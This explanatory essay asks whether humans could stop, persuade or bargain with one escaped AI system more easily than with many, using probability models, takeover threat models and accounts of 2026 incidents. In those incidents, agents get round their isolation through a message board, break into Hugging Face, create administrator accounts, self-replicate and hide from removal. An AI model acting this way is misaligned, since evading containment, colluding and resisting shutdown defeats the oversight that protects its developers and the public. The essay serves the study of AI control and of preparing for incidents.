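# Stopping, persuading and bargaining with many AI systems instead of one

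## The two claims and the terms they use

In writing on artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot easily stop or redirect them. Most research covers how to prevent this. A smaller body of work covers what people could do afterwards, which depends partly on how many systems they would face. Some writers hold that many independent systems would be worse than one, because nobody could switch them all off, persuade them all or strike a deal with them all. Others hold that many systems would have rivalries and separate weaknesses, while a single dominant system would leave people with no other system to turn to.

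Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In the first, one AI system with goals its makers never intended has taken over most of the world's large data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. It has locked the engineers out, and no other system can challenge it. People could try to cut the power to those buildings, change the system's course by argument or evidence, or offer it something useful to its goals, such as the labor that keeps power stations running. Each attempt has only one target, so a single success would solve the problem everywhere, though a single failure might leave people without another chance.

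In the second case, forty such systems have divided the computers among themselves. They trade, they compete for chips and electricity, and none can give orders to the rest. People could shut one down, but one of the other thirty-nine would probably take over its computers. A promise from one system binds only that system. But a system that is losing to the others might benefit from human help, which the lone system in the first case may never need.

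Neither case describes the present. AI systems that hold power against everyone's will, and with which humans would have to negotiate, are still hypothetical, but AI agents (programs built around an AI model that carry out long plans with little supervision) have already coordinated and broken into computers. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) recounts how agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems during the summer of 2026. In the best-known incident, more than 1,200 agents at OpenAI took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face, and about 700 of them attacked it directly, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR that is described in *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026).

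People disagree about how long a takeover by many AI agents will remain hypothetical. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.

### Counting systems

The systems in both invented cases are misaligned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines a system as misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. The definition does not require malice. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it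 and went to the old place, because it had learned the wrong goal.

An AI system stores what it has learned in its model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. One model can therefore run in a thousand buildings at once, which makes it harder to say what counts as "one system".

The usual terms, "unipolar" and "multipolar", come from international relations. In a unipolar outcome, a single AI system, or a group of systems acting as a unit, holds decisive power. In a multipolar outcome, several systems with separate goals hold power and none dominates the rest. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar outcome more briefly as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

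An older word for the unipolar case is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. The term also covers a democratic world republic, or a world of many independent agents that all enforce the same moral code. By that standard, forty AI systems that agreed on common rules and could enforce them would be a singleton, even though all forty still existed.

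The agents at OpenAI show why counting individual agents is misleading. Their developers had meant to isolate them from one another, but the agents found a flaw in an internal software repository and turned it into a message board. OpenAI wiped the repository on July 6, but by July 8 the agents had another way to post. Chua reports that more than a thousand agents exchanged over 70,000 files and messages. In terms of polarity, they look more like one group than a thousand separate powers, because they pooled their discoveries and joined in the same attack.

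The number of rival AI systems doesn't determine how many places they run in. Forty rival systems might each run in one well-known building, while a single system might run from copies on every continent. The phrase "distributed AI world" here means a multipolar outcome in which the systems also run in many places, under many operators or none. Such a world combines many goals with many locations, and each creates different problems for anyone trying to regain control.

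The number of systems also matters. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, separates an "AI-oligopoly" of a few competing systems from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. Game theory suits the oligopoly because it studies the choices of identifiable players, while economics and evolutionary theory suit the diluted world, where no single player's choice matters much. Forty systems lie somewhere in between, and a strategy that works on four, such as finding out which two distrust each other, may be useless against four million.

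### Extremely costly, or impossible

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for cases in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to systems with "no clear path to regaining control", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the 2025 phrase and adds that either a single system or many could drive such a scenario.

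The newer wording separates two situations that the older wording combined. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme on this difference. Where regaining control is extremely costly, governments need a response plan. They must first contain the systems by denying them the data centers, networks, power, factories and robots they depend on. They must then neutralize the threat before lifting the containment, because lifting it sooner would bring the threat back. Where regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only useful work is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control would be extremely costly instead of impossible.

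Recovery means that humans regain the ability to decide what AI systems may do. The disagreement over one system or many is about whether having more systems moves a case from "impossible" to "extremely costly", or the reverse.

### The claim that many are worse

Millidge reports that writers on AI safety have generally seen a world of many AIs as worse than a world of one, for two reasons. The first is that nobody can make sure every system in a large population has acceptable goals. The second is competition. If some systems spend part of their resources on human welfare and others spend everything on growth, the second group expands faster and eventually holds most of the resources, even if nearly every system started out friendly.

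As a claim about recovery, the argument has three parts, which writers often run together.

An off-switch is any action that reliably stops a system everywhere it runs, together with someone able and authorized to take it. Forty AI systems may need forty off-switches. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. Switching off one instance ends the wider activity only if the others depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. Isolation boundaries and coordinated shutdown procedures can preserve the power to intervene, so the paper does not conclude that distribution makes a network uncontrollable. But those measures have to cover the entire process, and someone has to build them beforehand.

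There is also no single system to persuade. If one system dominates, an argument or piece of evidence that changes its conduct changes everything at once. Among competing systems, it changes only one, and perhaps not for long. A system persuaded to leave a river or a power grid to humans is at a disadvantage against rivals that do not, and the selection that Millidge describes works against it. Andrew Critch has described the limiting case, in which the harm comes from processes that continue regardless of which agents carry out each step, so persuading any one agent would not prevent it.

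Many AI systems also offer no single counterpart to bargain with, meaning a party that can make an agreement and keep it on behalf of everything it controls. A dominant system could, at least in principle, be such a party. When there are many systems, each can agree only for itself, and the last to agree can demand more than the first. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues similarly that if AI development spreads to more countries, governments will find it harder to agree on restraint because there are more individual actors to appease. That argument is about states that want to limit AI, and it applies to AI systems only to the extent that they also act separately and each can spoil the result for the rest.

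Humans can be able to stop, persuade or bargain with AI systems without being able to do all three. For example, forty systems with no shared spokesman might still depend on the same few chip factories, so humans could stop them all without being able to talk to them. A single system might be impossible to stop but still have something to gain from a deal.

Defenders of the pessimistic claim also seldom spell out what they are comparing many systems with. Having no single system to stop is a disadvantage only if humans could have stopped a single system. They could not stop a singleton in Bostrom's sense, which by definition can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The claim is strongest when the comparison is with a weaker kind of unipolar outcome, in which one system dominates but still depends on things that humans can reach.

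### The claim that one is worse

Bostrom himself thought the main danger of a singleton was that a bad one would be hard to correct. If one state among many adopts a ruinous system, its competitors may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people can leave, and more successful neighbors supply a model for reform. None of these correctives would work under a bad singleton, because they all depend on there being other states.

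The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein develop the point for AI in a draft paper, *The Polarity Problem*. They suppose that each new superintelligent, power-seeking system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler, whereas if a large population survives, about ten percent of it will be on humanity's side. They think the second outcome is better because a critical mass of friendly systems may be enough to protect humans even when most systems are unfriendly. Humans may also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in alliances with larger ones.

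The arithmetic depends on whether the systems' chances of being friendly are independent. If each of forty systems has an independent 10 percent chance, the expected number of friendly ones is four, and the probability of having none is 0.9 to the fortieth power, or about 1.5 percent. If the systems instead share whatever makes a system friendly or unfriendly, such as the training method, they will tend to turn out alike. At the extreme, the probability of having no friendly system is 90 percent, the same as with a single system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even ostensibly independent models may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. This leaves open whether they would also share goals, but independence cannot simply be assumed.

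Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgment tentative. In a world of many superintelligences that fight long wars, they write, humanity could become a "civilian casualty", and if such wars were likely enough it might be safer to gamble once on a single system. Most of their paper asks which outcome to expect. In their simplest model the first system to become powerful attacks the second, and one system ends up alone whenever

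attack time < lag time + defense time,

where the lag is the second system's delay behind the first. With average values of 6 for attack, 60 for lag and 3 for defense, a unipolar outcome is nearly certain. With 30, 15 and 3 its probability falls to about 0.3 percent. For recovery this carries a warning: the rivals on whom humans might rely have to survive each other first.

Duettmann, in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, takes the same side, arguing from the design of institutions and computer systems. Concentrating technological capability in one place creates a single point of failure that is more exposed to catastrophic accidents and a tempting target for attack and extortion. One organization will also do less adversarial testing than many organizations would, so a deceptive AI is more likely to go undetected. Duettmann grants that multipolar worlds have their own dangers, including constant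 takeover attempts and the chance that some small actor acquires the means to kill everyone.

Most of this argument applies while humans are still in control, and part of it reverses if they lose control. A fault that can bring down a central system is a disaster for people who rely on it, but an opportunity for people trying to bring it down. Bostrom's point that a single system leaves nothing outside it still holds. In perhaps its most hopeful version, given by a reader who replied to Duettmann, humans might be unable to defeat either of two superintelligent systems but still be able to decide which one won if the two were in conflict.

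That hope requires the systems to remain rivals when humans are involved, but Thane Ruthenis has argued that mutually misaligned systems would ally against humans. In Millidge's less dramatic version, the other systems can contain a rogue one and eventually shut it down, much as a working society contains its criminals, provided that attack is not much easier than defense and enough of the population is aligned. The second condition assumes that humans lost control of some systems but more or less kept control of many others.

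### Stopping the systems or settling with them

The two sides sometimes mean different things by recovery. An engineer may mean that the systems are off, while a diplomat may mean that they keep running on terms people can accept, with certain land, energy or decisions reserved for humans and some reason to expect the arrangement to last. Gruetzemacher's scheme allows a halfway state, in which a system survives containment but cannot operate freely, though only until someone neutralizes the threat.

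Spreading AI systems across many owners and machines makes a complete shutdown harder, because whoever attempts it has to find every copy. It may also make a settlement easier, if it gives each system a reason to fear the others and therefore a use for human cooperation. A single system is easier to shut down, and only one party has to sign a settlement, but nobody else is strong enough to hold that system to the terms afterwards.

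"Tolerable" also needs a lower limit, because otherwise any surrender would count as a settlement. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an outcome they call permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the course of civilization and every realistic means of regaining it, though they may remain alive and prosperous. A comfortable arrangement that humans could never revise would fit that description, so a settlement counts as recovery only if people can still reopen its terms.

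## When more systems make stopping harder and when they make it easier

Stopping the systems is the route to recovery that is easiest to quantify. Suppose ten AI systems are out of control and humans have a 90 percent chance of stopping any one of them. Someone who believes a single survivor could cause disaster will put the humans' chance of success at about 35 percent, while someone who believes it would take four survivors acting together will put it at almost 99 percent. The estimates differ only because the two people disagree about how many survivors it would take to cause disaster.

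The probabilities in these examples are invented because nobody knows the real ones. The examples are useful for finding out which assumptions the answer depends on.

### One survivor or several

Let p be the chance of stopping any one system and n the number of systems. If any survivor is enough for disaster, humans succeed only when every attempt works:

chance of success = p^n

If humans must stop all ten systems, and stop each one independently with probability p = 0.9, their chance of success is 0.9^10, or about 0.349. They would stop nine of the ten on average, but stopping only nine counts as a failure.

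*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) applies the any-survivor rule to AI agents that copy themselves from one computer to another. Air and colleagues write that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point because "every copy must be disabled". The rule fits a system that can do enough damage alone or could rebuild the whole population from a single copy.

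Now suppose that no system can cause the disaster by itself, perhaps because none has enough computing power to hold an electricity grid against its operators. Humans then need to stop only some number k of the n systems, and the binomial distribution gives their chance:

chance of success = the sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j systems out of n. If at least four surviving systems are needed to cause a disaster, humans must stop at least seven of the ten to prevent one. The chances of stopping exactly seven, eight, nine and ten are 0.057, 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to 0.987.

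Four survivors would also have to cooperate. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that collusion tends to get harder as the parties become more numerous and their knowledge, situations and roles become more diverse and adversarial. His argument is about question-answering systems that people set up partly to check one another. It only indirectly supports the hope that escaped systems would fail to cooperate, because nobody would have designed their rivalries to prevent collusion.

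Adding systems can have opposite effects, depending on whether the dangerous number of survivors is a fixed count or a share of the population, as the following figures for p = 0.9 show.

| Number of systems | Humans must stop all | Humans can tolerate three survivors | Humans can tolerate 30 percent surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.423 | over 0.999 |

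A fixed count suits harms that need a certain amount of equipment or skill, however many other systems exist. A share suits contests in which the systems that humans fail to stop must outweigh everyone else, including any systems still on the human side. In such contests, a larger population makes the result more predictable, which favors humans if they can expect to stop well over the required share.

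### Compared with one stronger system

These figures do not yet show whether ten systems are better or worse than one. A single dominant system would presumably be harder to stop than any of ten that had divided its resources. Suppose humans have a 0.5 chance against it. If any survivor is enough for disaster, the single system is the better prospect, because 0.5 is more than 0.349. The two cases break even when

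p^10 = 0.5, so p = 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.933.

Humans should therefore prefer to face ten systems only if each is far easier to stop than the single one. With forty systems, the break-even chance of stopping each one rises to 0.983, and with a thousand it is above 0.999. But if humans have to stop only seven of the ten, a chance of about 0.645 against each matches the single system, so splitting the power has to weaken each part only a little.

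The result also depends on the starting figure of 0.5. If a single system were so dominant that humans had only a 0.1 chance of stopping it, they would do better against ten systems once p passed 0.794, even under the any-survivor rule.

A second attempt can also reverse the ranking, making the ten systems easier to stop than the single one. If humans get another independent try at whatever survived the first, their chance of stopping each of the ten rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and their chance of stopping all ten rises to 0.904, compared with 0.75 for two tries at the single system. This holds only if the survivors have done nothing irreversible between the rounds and have learned nothing from the first.

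### What the systems share

Multiplying the ten probabilities together is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that success or failure against one system doesn't change the odds against the others. At the opposite extreme, all ten systems share a design, and a single method has a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them and a 10 percent chance of stopping none. Humans then succeed with probability 0.9 whether they need to stop all ten or only seven. With independent attempts, the probability would be 0.349 if they needed to stop all ten and 0.987 if they needed to stop only seven. Similarity among the systems therefore improves humans' chances when they must stop every system, but reduces them when they can succeed with a few still running.

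Most real cases would lie between these extremes. Let c be the chance that one action stops every system at once, for example by cutting off a supply they all need or by using a flaw in software they all run. If that action fails, humans still have their separate attempts:

chance of success = c + (1 − c) × p^n

With c = 0.2 and the earlier figures, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.349, or 0.479. That is still slightly worse than the 0.5 for the single system, and c would have to exceed 0.232 for the group to be easier to stop. For forty systems the formula gives 0.212, nearly all of it from the common action. As n grows, p^n shrinks toward zero and the chance of success approaches c. People who faced thousands of systems and had to stop every one would gain almost nothing from getting better at stopping them one by one.

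Engineers have studied the same problem with the opposite aim of keeping a system running. They install several pumps or computers so that a plant still works when one fails, but a single event or flaw can disable several components together, which is called a common-cause failure. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, describes how such failures bypass redundancy. They affect groups of identical or similar components that do the same job in comparable conditions, and diversity reduces these failures but never eliminates them. This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to shut down a varied population of AI systems, because the systems may still share some weakness, though how alike AI models are has to be measured.

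The standard engineering shortcut is the beta factor. Lagos and Ávila (2026) explain in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* that it divides a component's failure rate into independent failures and common events that disable the whole group. Beta is the share that comes from common events. Typical values run from 1 to 10 percent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) applies a scoring method to digital controls in nuclear plants. An analyst grades a system on eight subfactors, adds the scores and divides by 51,000 to get beta, which ranges from 0.001 for the best grade in every category to 0.3 for the worst.

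These values can be applied to AI systems by keeping the total chance of stopping each one at 0.9 and attributing part of that chance to a common cause. If the common cause accounts for a tenth of it, the probability that humans stop all ten systems is 0.374. If it accounts for three tenths, the worst engineering score, the probability is 0.437. Both are higher than the 0.349 for independent stops, but neither reaches 0.5. However, the engineering values are a poor guide to a deliberate campaign. Plant designers work to remove common causes and the remaining ones occur by accident, whereas people trying to regain control would search for them. An AI system that understood the danger would also search for them, in order to remove them.

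How often two systems fail together does not determine how often all of them do. Lagos and Ávila compare several failure models, adjusted to give every pair of components the same dependence. In the "lethal-shock" model, each common event disables everything still working. In the "binomial failure rate" model, each component has its own chance of surviving the event. With thirty components and a pairwise beta of 20 percent, an average of 1.24 components fail at the first failure in the lethal-shock model and 6.0 in the binomial one. Yet only a lethal shock has a realistic chance of disabling all thirty at once, because in the binomial model each component would have to fail separately, with probability 0.2. A study that found two AI models to be similar would therefore barely narrow the possible values of c.

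Even for ordinary machinery, engineers generally know a lot about a component's total failure rate but very little about how much of it involves other components, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). For AI systems outside human control, there would be no operating record of either.

### Copies that come back

So far a stopped system has stayed stopped. An AI that can copy itself adds regrowth, the return of a population of copies after humans have removed most of it. Suppose each copy produces new ones at rate b per day while humans remove copies at rate r per day. The expected number after t days is

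N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − r)t)

where e is about 2.718. The population shrinks whenever r is greater than b. Starting with 1,000 copies, b = 0.1 and r = 0.3, it shrinks at a net rate of 0.2 a day and reaches an expected single copy after about 35 days.

If the campaign ends after 20 days, about 18 copies remain. With nobody removing them, they multiply at 0.1 a day and number 1,000 again 40 days later. Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, have also returned in this way. Humans might reasonably think they have won when the campaign ends, because they have removed 98 percent of the population.

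Stopping on day 35, when the expected number of remaining copies is one, would also be a mistake. That number is an average over cases in which no copies remain and cases in which several do. If copying and removal happen at random at these rates, the chance that every copy is gone by then is only a little over one half. To be 99 percent confident that none remain, humans would have to keep searching for three more weeks, until about day 56, even though the copies would probably already be gone.

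The test by Air and colleagues gives some idea of real rates. An AI model broke into a series of prepared computers and installed working copies of itself on four machines across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy generally took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compared this with the median of ten days that a company takes to detect an intrusion. If humans needed a median of ten days to find and remove each copy, r would be about 0.07, below the example's b of 0.1, and the population would grow throughout the campaign.

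An hour per copy is nevertheless a poor estimate of b. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become a million in 20 hours, and suitable computers would run out. The machines in the test each had one easily exploited flaw and no defenses, and the experimenters told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with the right chips is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In practice, b would depend mostly on the supply of such machines, which humans can restrict.

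The removal rate depends on who has the authority to remove agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that if agents run across many organizations, a self-sustaining population could outlive its original task, and no party would have the power to shut all of it down. Each organization could still limit its own contribution beforehand by capping the number of agents and how much they may spend. Such caps reduce both the starting population and its early growth.

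Cooperation among the copies changes the picture again. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, begin with a growth equation of the same kind, in which a population of independent agents grows or shrinks at the same percentage rate whatever its size. They then let agents pool their efforts to break into new computers, so that a larger group succeeds more often. In their illustration a joint attempt by sixteen agents succeeds 10 percent of the time, while the population needs 20 percent to replace its losses. The gain from cooperation is slight, and each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4 percent. Even so, there is a critical size:

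16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents.

A group below that size dies out and a larger one grows, although the individual agents are the same.

This partly helps with recovery. Humans who pushed such a population well below its critical size would not have to find every copy, because the rest would dwindle. But the threshold exists only because copies keep disappearing at a steady rate. If people thought they had won and stopped removing copies, the success rate the copies needed would fall toward zero, and the critical size would fall too. Better agents also lower the critical size. If the sixteen succeeded 12 percent of the time instead of 10, about 244 would be enough.

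Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and do not estimate how close current agents are to any threshold. They note that OpenAI's published tests of agents working together on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. The model also assumes that computers never become scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Relaxing either assumption would slow the growth of large groups.

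### What a real case would have to settle

Applying this arithmetic to a real loss of control requires knowing how many surviving systems are too many, how strong each one is, what they share and how fast they return. The formulas treat the systems as equals, but real ones would differ. Suppose humans have a 0.95 chance of stopping each of nine systems and a 0.5 chance of stopping the tenth. The average is 0.905, but the chance of stopping all ten is only 0.315, and even certain success against the first nine would raise it only to 0.5. Strength also affects what a system can do if it survives. One system with half the world's data centers may matter more than eight with a few buildings each, and a hub that connects the others may matter more than its own size suggests.

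Most seriously, the model leaves out that the AI systems would adapt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes replicating systems that might hide their operations and resist shutdown while continuing to improve. That would lower p and r during the campaign and might raise b. Systems that had competed with one another could start cooperating once humans attacked, and fewer survivors would then be enough for disaster. Humans would learn too, and a method that worked on the first system might make the second easier to stop. The formulas don't show which side would learn faster.

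A population can become harder to remove even if no copy learns anything. Suppose that 950 of the 1,000 copies are easy to find, with r = 0.3, and the other 50 happen to run in places where r is only 0.05. The average removal rate starts at almost 0.29, so the campaign appears to be going nearly as well as before. The total falls to about 149 on day 17, then rises because most of the remaining copies are hidden ones, which multiply faster than humans remove them. On day 35, when the simpler calculation predicted a single copy, there are about 289. Officials who measured progress by the number of copies removed would see good results for the first two weeks. To notice the problem in time, they would have to estimate removal rates separately for different kinds of hiding place, including those where they had found very few copies.

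## What it takes to switch off one AI system or many

Shutting down an AI system takes several steps. Someone has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular system, find everywhere that system runs, gain access to those machines, have the authority to stop them, act in time and confirm that nothing is still running. The examples so far treated all this as a single action with a 90 percent chance of success for each system. If the seven steps succeed or fail independently, each must work about 98.5 percent of the time to reach that figure. If each works 95 percent of the time, the overall chance is only about 70 percent.

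With many systems, people have to repeat some of these steps for each system but can do others once for all of them. For example, one government order might cover forty systems, but someone would still have to check that each one had shut down.

### Three incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, each discovered that AI agents in their own security tests had reached real systems on the internet. Shutdown was easy in these cases because each organization could end its own tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, AISI's *Incident Report* and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

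| Organization | Start of the activity behind the incident | How and when the organization noticed | End of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 8 | Security alert, July 19 | July 19–20, with one more copy found on July 29 |
| AISI | July 25 | Security alert, July 28 | July 28, within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic | April | Review of old test records, July 23 | July 23 |

AISI responded quickly once it was alerted, but nobody there had noticed anything for three days. Its staff were not watching the test as it ran. A general security monitor raised the alarm because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behavior sooner.

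OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using internet access they should not have had. On June 27, another alert led staff to a security test in which agents were probing the internal network. Staff had the means to end the test, but those on call did not judge the activity serious enough and advised that there was no need to stop it. After a further alert on July 5, OpenAI took the affected software offline but resumed the security tests on July 7.

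OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but didn't name its owner. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. The two companies didn't realize until July 20 that the same stolen credentials appeared in both of their investigations. OpenAI therefore needed Hugging Face's help, and a week after the intrusion ended, to learn that its own agents were probably responsible. In the meantime Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it couldn't switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers.

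Confirming the shutdown took longer still. By July 23, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down everything that used that family of models, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On July 29, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version even though it had full authority to search its own operations. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, because other agents could have used them after the first ones stopped.

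Having several AI companies did help in one respect, because OpenAI's disclosure of its incident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organization. It reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. By September the total had risen to four. In a wider search, Anthropic had its model Claude review 9.2 million flagged test records and found no other case as severe. That method would be much less reliable if models concealed one another's misbehavior.

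If forty unrelated systems were out of control, people would have to repeat most of this work for each one. It would also be harder to identify which system was behind a large attack, because there would be forty suspects instead of one dominant system. Separate teams could work at the same time, so the operation need not take forty times as long, but it would last as long as the slowest shutdown. Any system still running could use that time to prepare.

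### Attribution in RAND's exercises

RAND, an American policy research organization, has studied how officials might respond if they did not know who was attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, held over two months from the spring of 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 of them played the senior officials who advise the U.S. president on national security.

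The participants first learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, participants would consider the attack an act of war and want to preempt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would want to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

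Participants therefore also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. These measures don't have to wait for attribution, but they mostly limit damage. People still have to identify the attacking system to stop it everywhere.

In the second half, set a week later, the organizers told participants that AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected but doubted the government could. They did not know which machines were most at risk. Many robots might have come from foreign manufacturers, whose help the government would need. Some participants thought each machine would need a physical switch, in case an agent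 had already compromised its software. Proposed counterattacks ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. However, the scenario assumed the agents had already spread around the world, so this pessimism is weak evidence of how likely such a spread is. The exercises are better evidence about missing preparations, such as a plan to find and disconnect compromised machines. They do not show how officials would have identified the attacker, because the organizers supplied the answer. Smith and colleagues also refer sometimes to "agents" and sometimes to "a rogue AI agent", so their results cannot be used to distinguish between one system with many copies and many rival systems.

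In RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published a few months earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) described similar gaps: governments and AI developers had no common framework for analyzing loss of control, no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also recommend that governments share information, track computing resources and consider requiring developers to report incidents. Developers, they say, should write and regularly rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

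A clear threshold might have helped OpenAI in June and early July, when staff had seen the agents' activity but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand its significance. A threshold would be less useful once a system had escaped. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain substantial control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

### How many switches there are

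What it takes to switch off a group of AI agents depends more on who runs the model and who holds its weights than on the number of agents. More than 1,200 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but one company could stop them because they all ran at OpenAI.

| How the model runs | Who would have to act | Could they stop every copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Only its developer runs it | The developer | Yes, if its records are complete |
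| Several cloud firms run it too | The developer and each cloud firm | Yes, if every firm cooperates |
| Anyone can download its weights | Everyone who runs a copy | No, because nobody has a complete list |
| An agent has started other agents | The model's provider, or whoever hosts each agent | Only if the agents share a provider or someone can trace them all |

When only the developer runs a model, users send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the weights. Even if five million people each had a personal agent with its own memory and errands, the developer could stop them all by no longer answering requests. But according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the software built around the model can supply an agent's memory and files. If the developer withdrew the model, that software could remain on the owner's computer, and the owner could connect it to a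 different model.

Even a single model is harder to switch off when several cloud firms run it. If four firms run it in their own data centers, all four have to shut it down, and if one waits an extra day, users and agents have a day to move their work there. The developer may be able to require a shutdown by contract. But if the firms are in different countries and one refuses, the developer may need help from that firm's government.

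An open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, may have no off-switch. Its developer can take down the download page but cannot recall the copies, which people may have altered, renamed or passed on. Even a complete list of downloads would not show where the model is running, because some people will have deleted their copies and others will have made more. Somani and colleagues point out that unmonitored access to such models, and the changes people make to them, also make problems harder to detect. The remaining options are to search for copies one at a time or to restrict the hardware and power they need.

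An agent that starts other agents can fall into any of these categories. If all the agents depend on one provider's model, the provider can cut them off without finding each one, but if they run from copied weights on rented computers, someone has to trace them individually. If one agent starts three others, each of those starts three more, and this continues for four generations, there are 121 agents, including the original. Investigators who lose track of just one of the first three also lose all its descendants, which makes 40 agents in all, or about a third of the total.

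*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts deployments by how much control one organization has over the agents. If a single organization governs every agent, it can act on all of them by itself. When several organizations deploy agents under common rules, each gives up that power and relies on the others. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. An agent can move from one of these situations to another without any change to its model, for example when a company connects an internal assistant to outside suppliers. A previously complete shutdown plan would then be incomplete.

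### Who can order a shutdown

The U.S. government has already forced a company to withdraw two models worldwide. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest models at the time. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it cut off everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the withdrawal shortly after midnight. On June 30, Anthropic announced that Commerce had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

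The order worked within hours because one company controlled access to both models. But it was an export restriction, so it cut off users without requiring Anthropic to stop running the models for its American staff. It would have had no effect on a copy that had escaped.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used a rule that lets it notify a company, privately and in writing, that the company needs a license to export something. It is unclear whether a user who receives a model's reply to a prompt has received an export. Users never see the weights, and Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. A lawsuit filed on June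 23 challenged the order.

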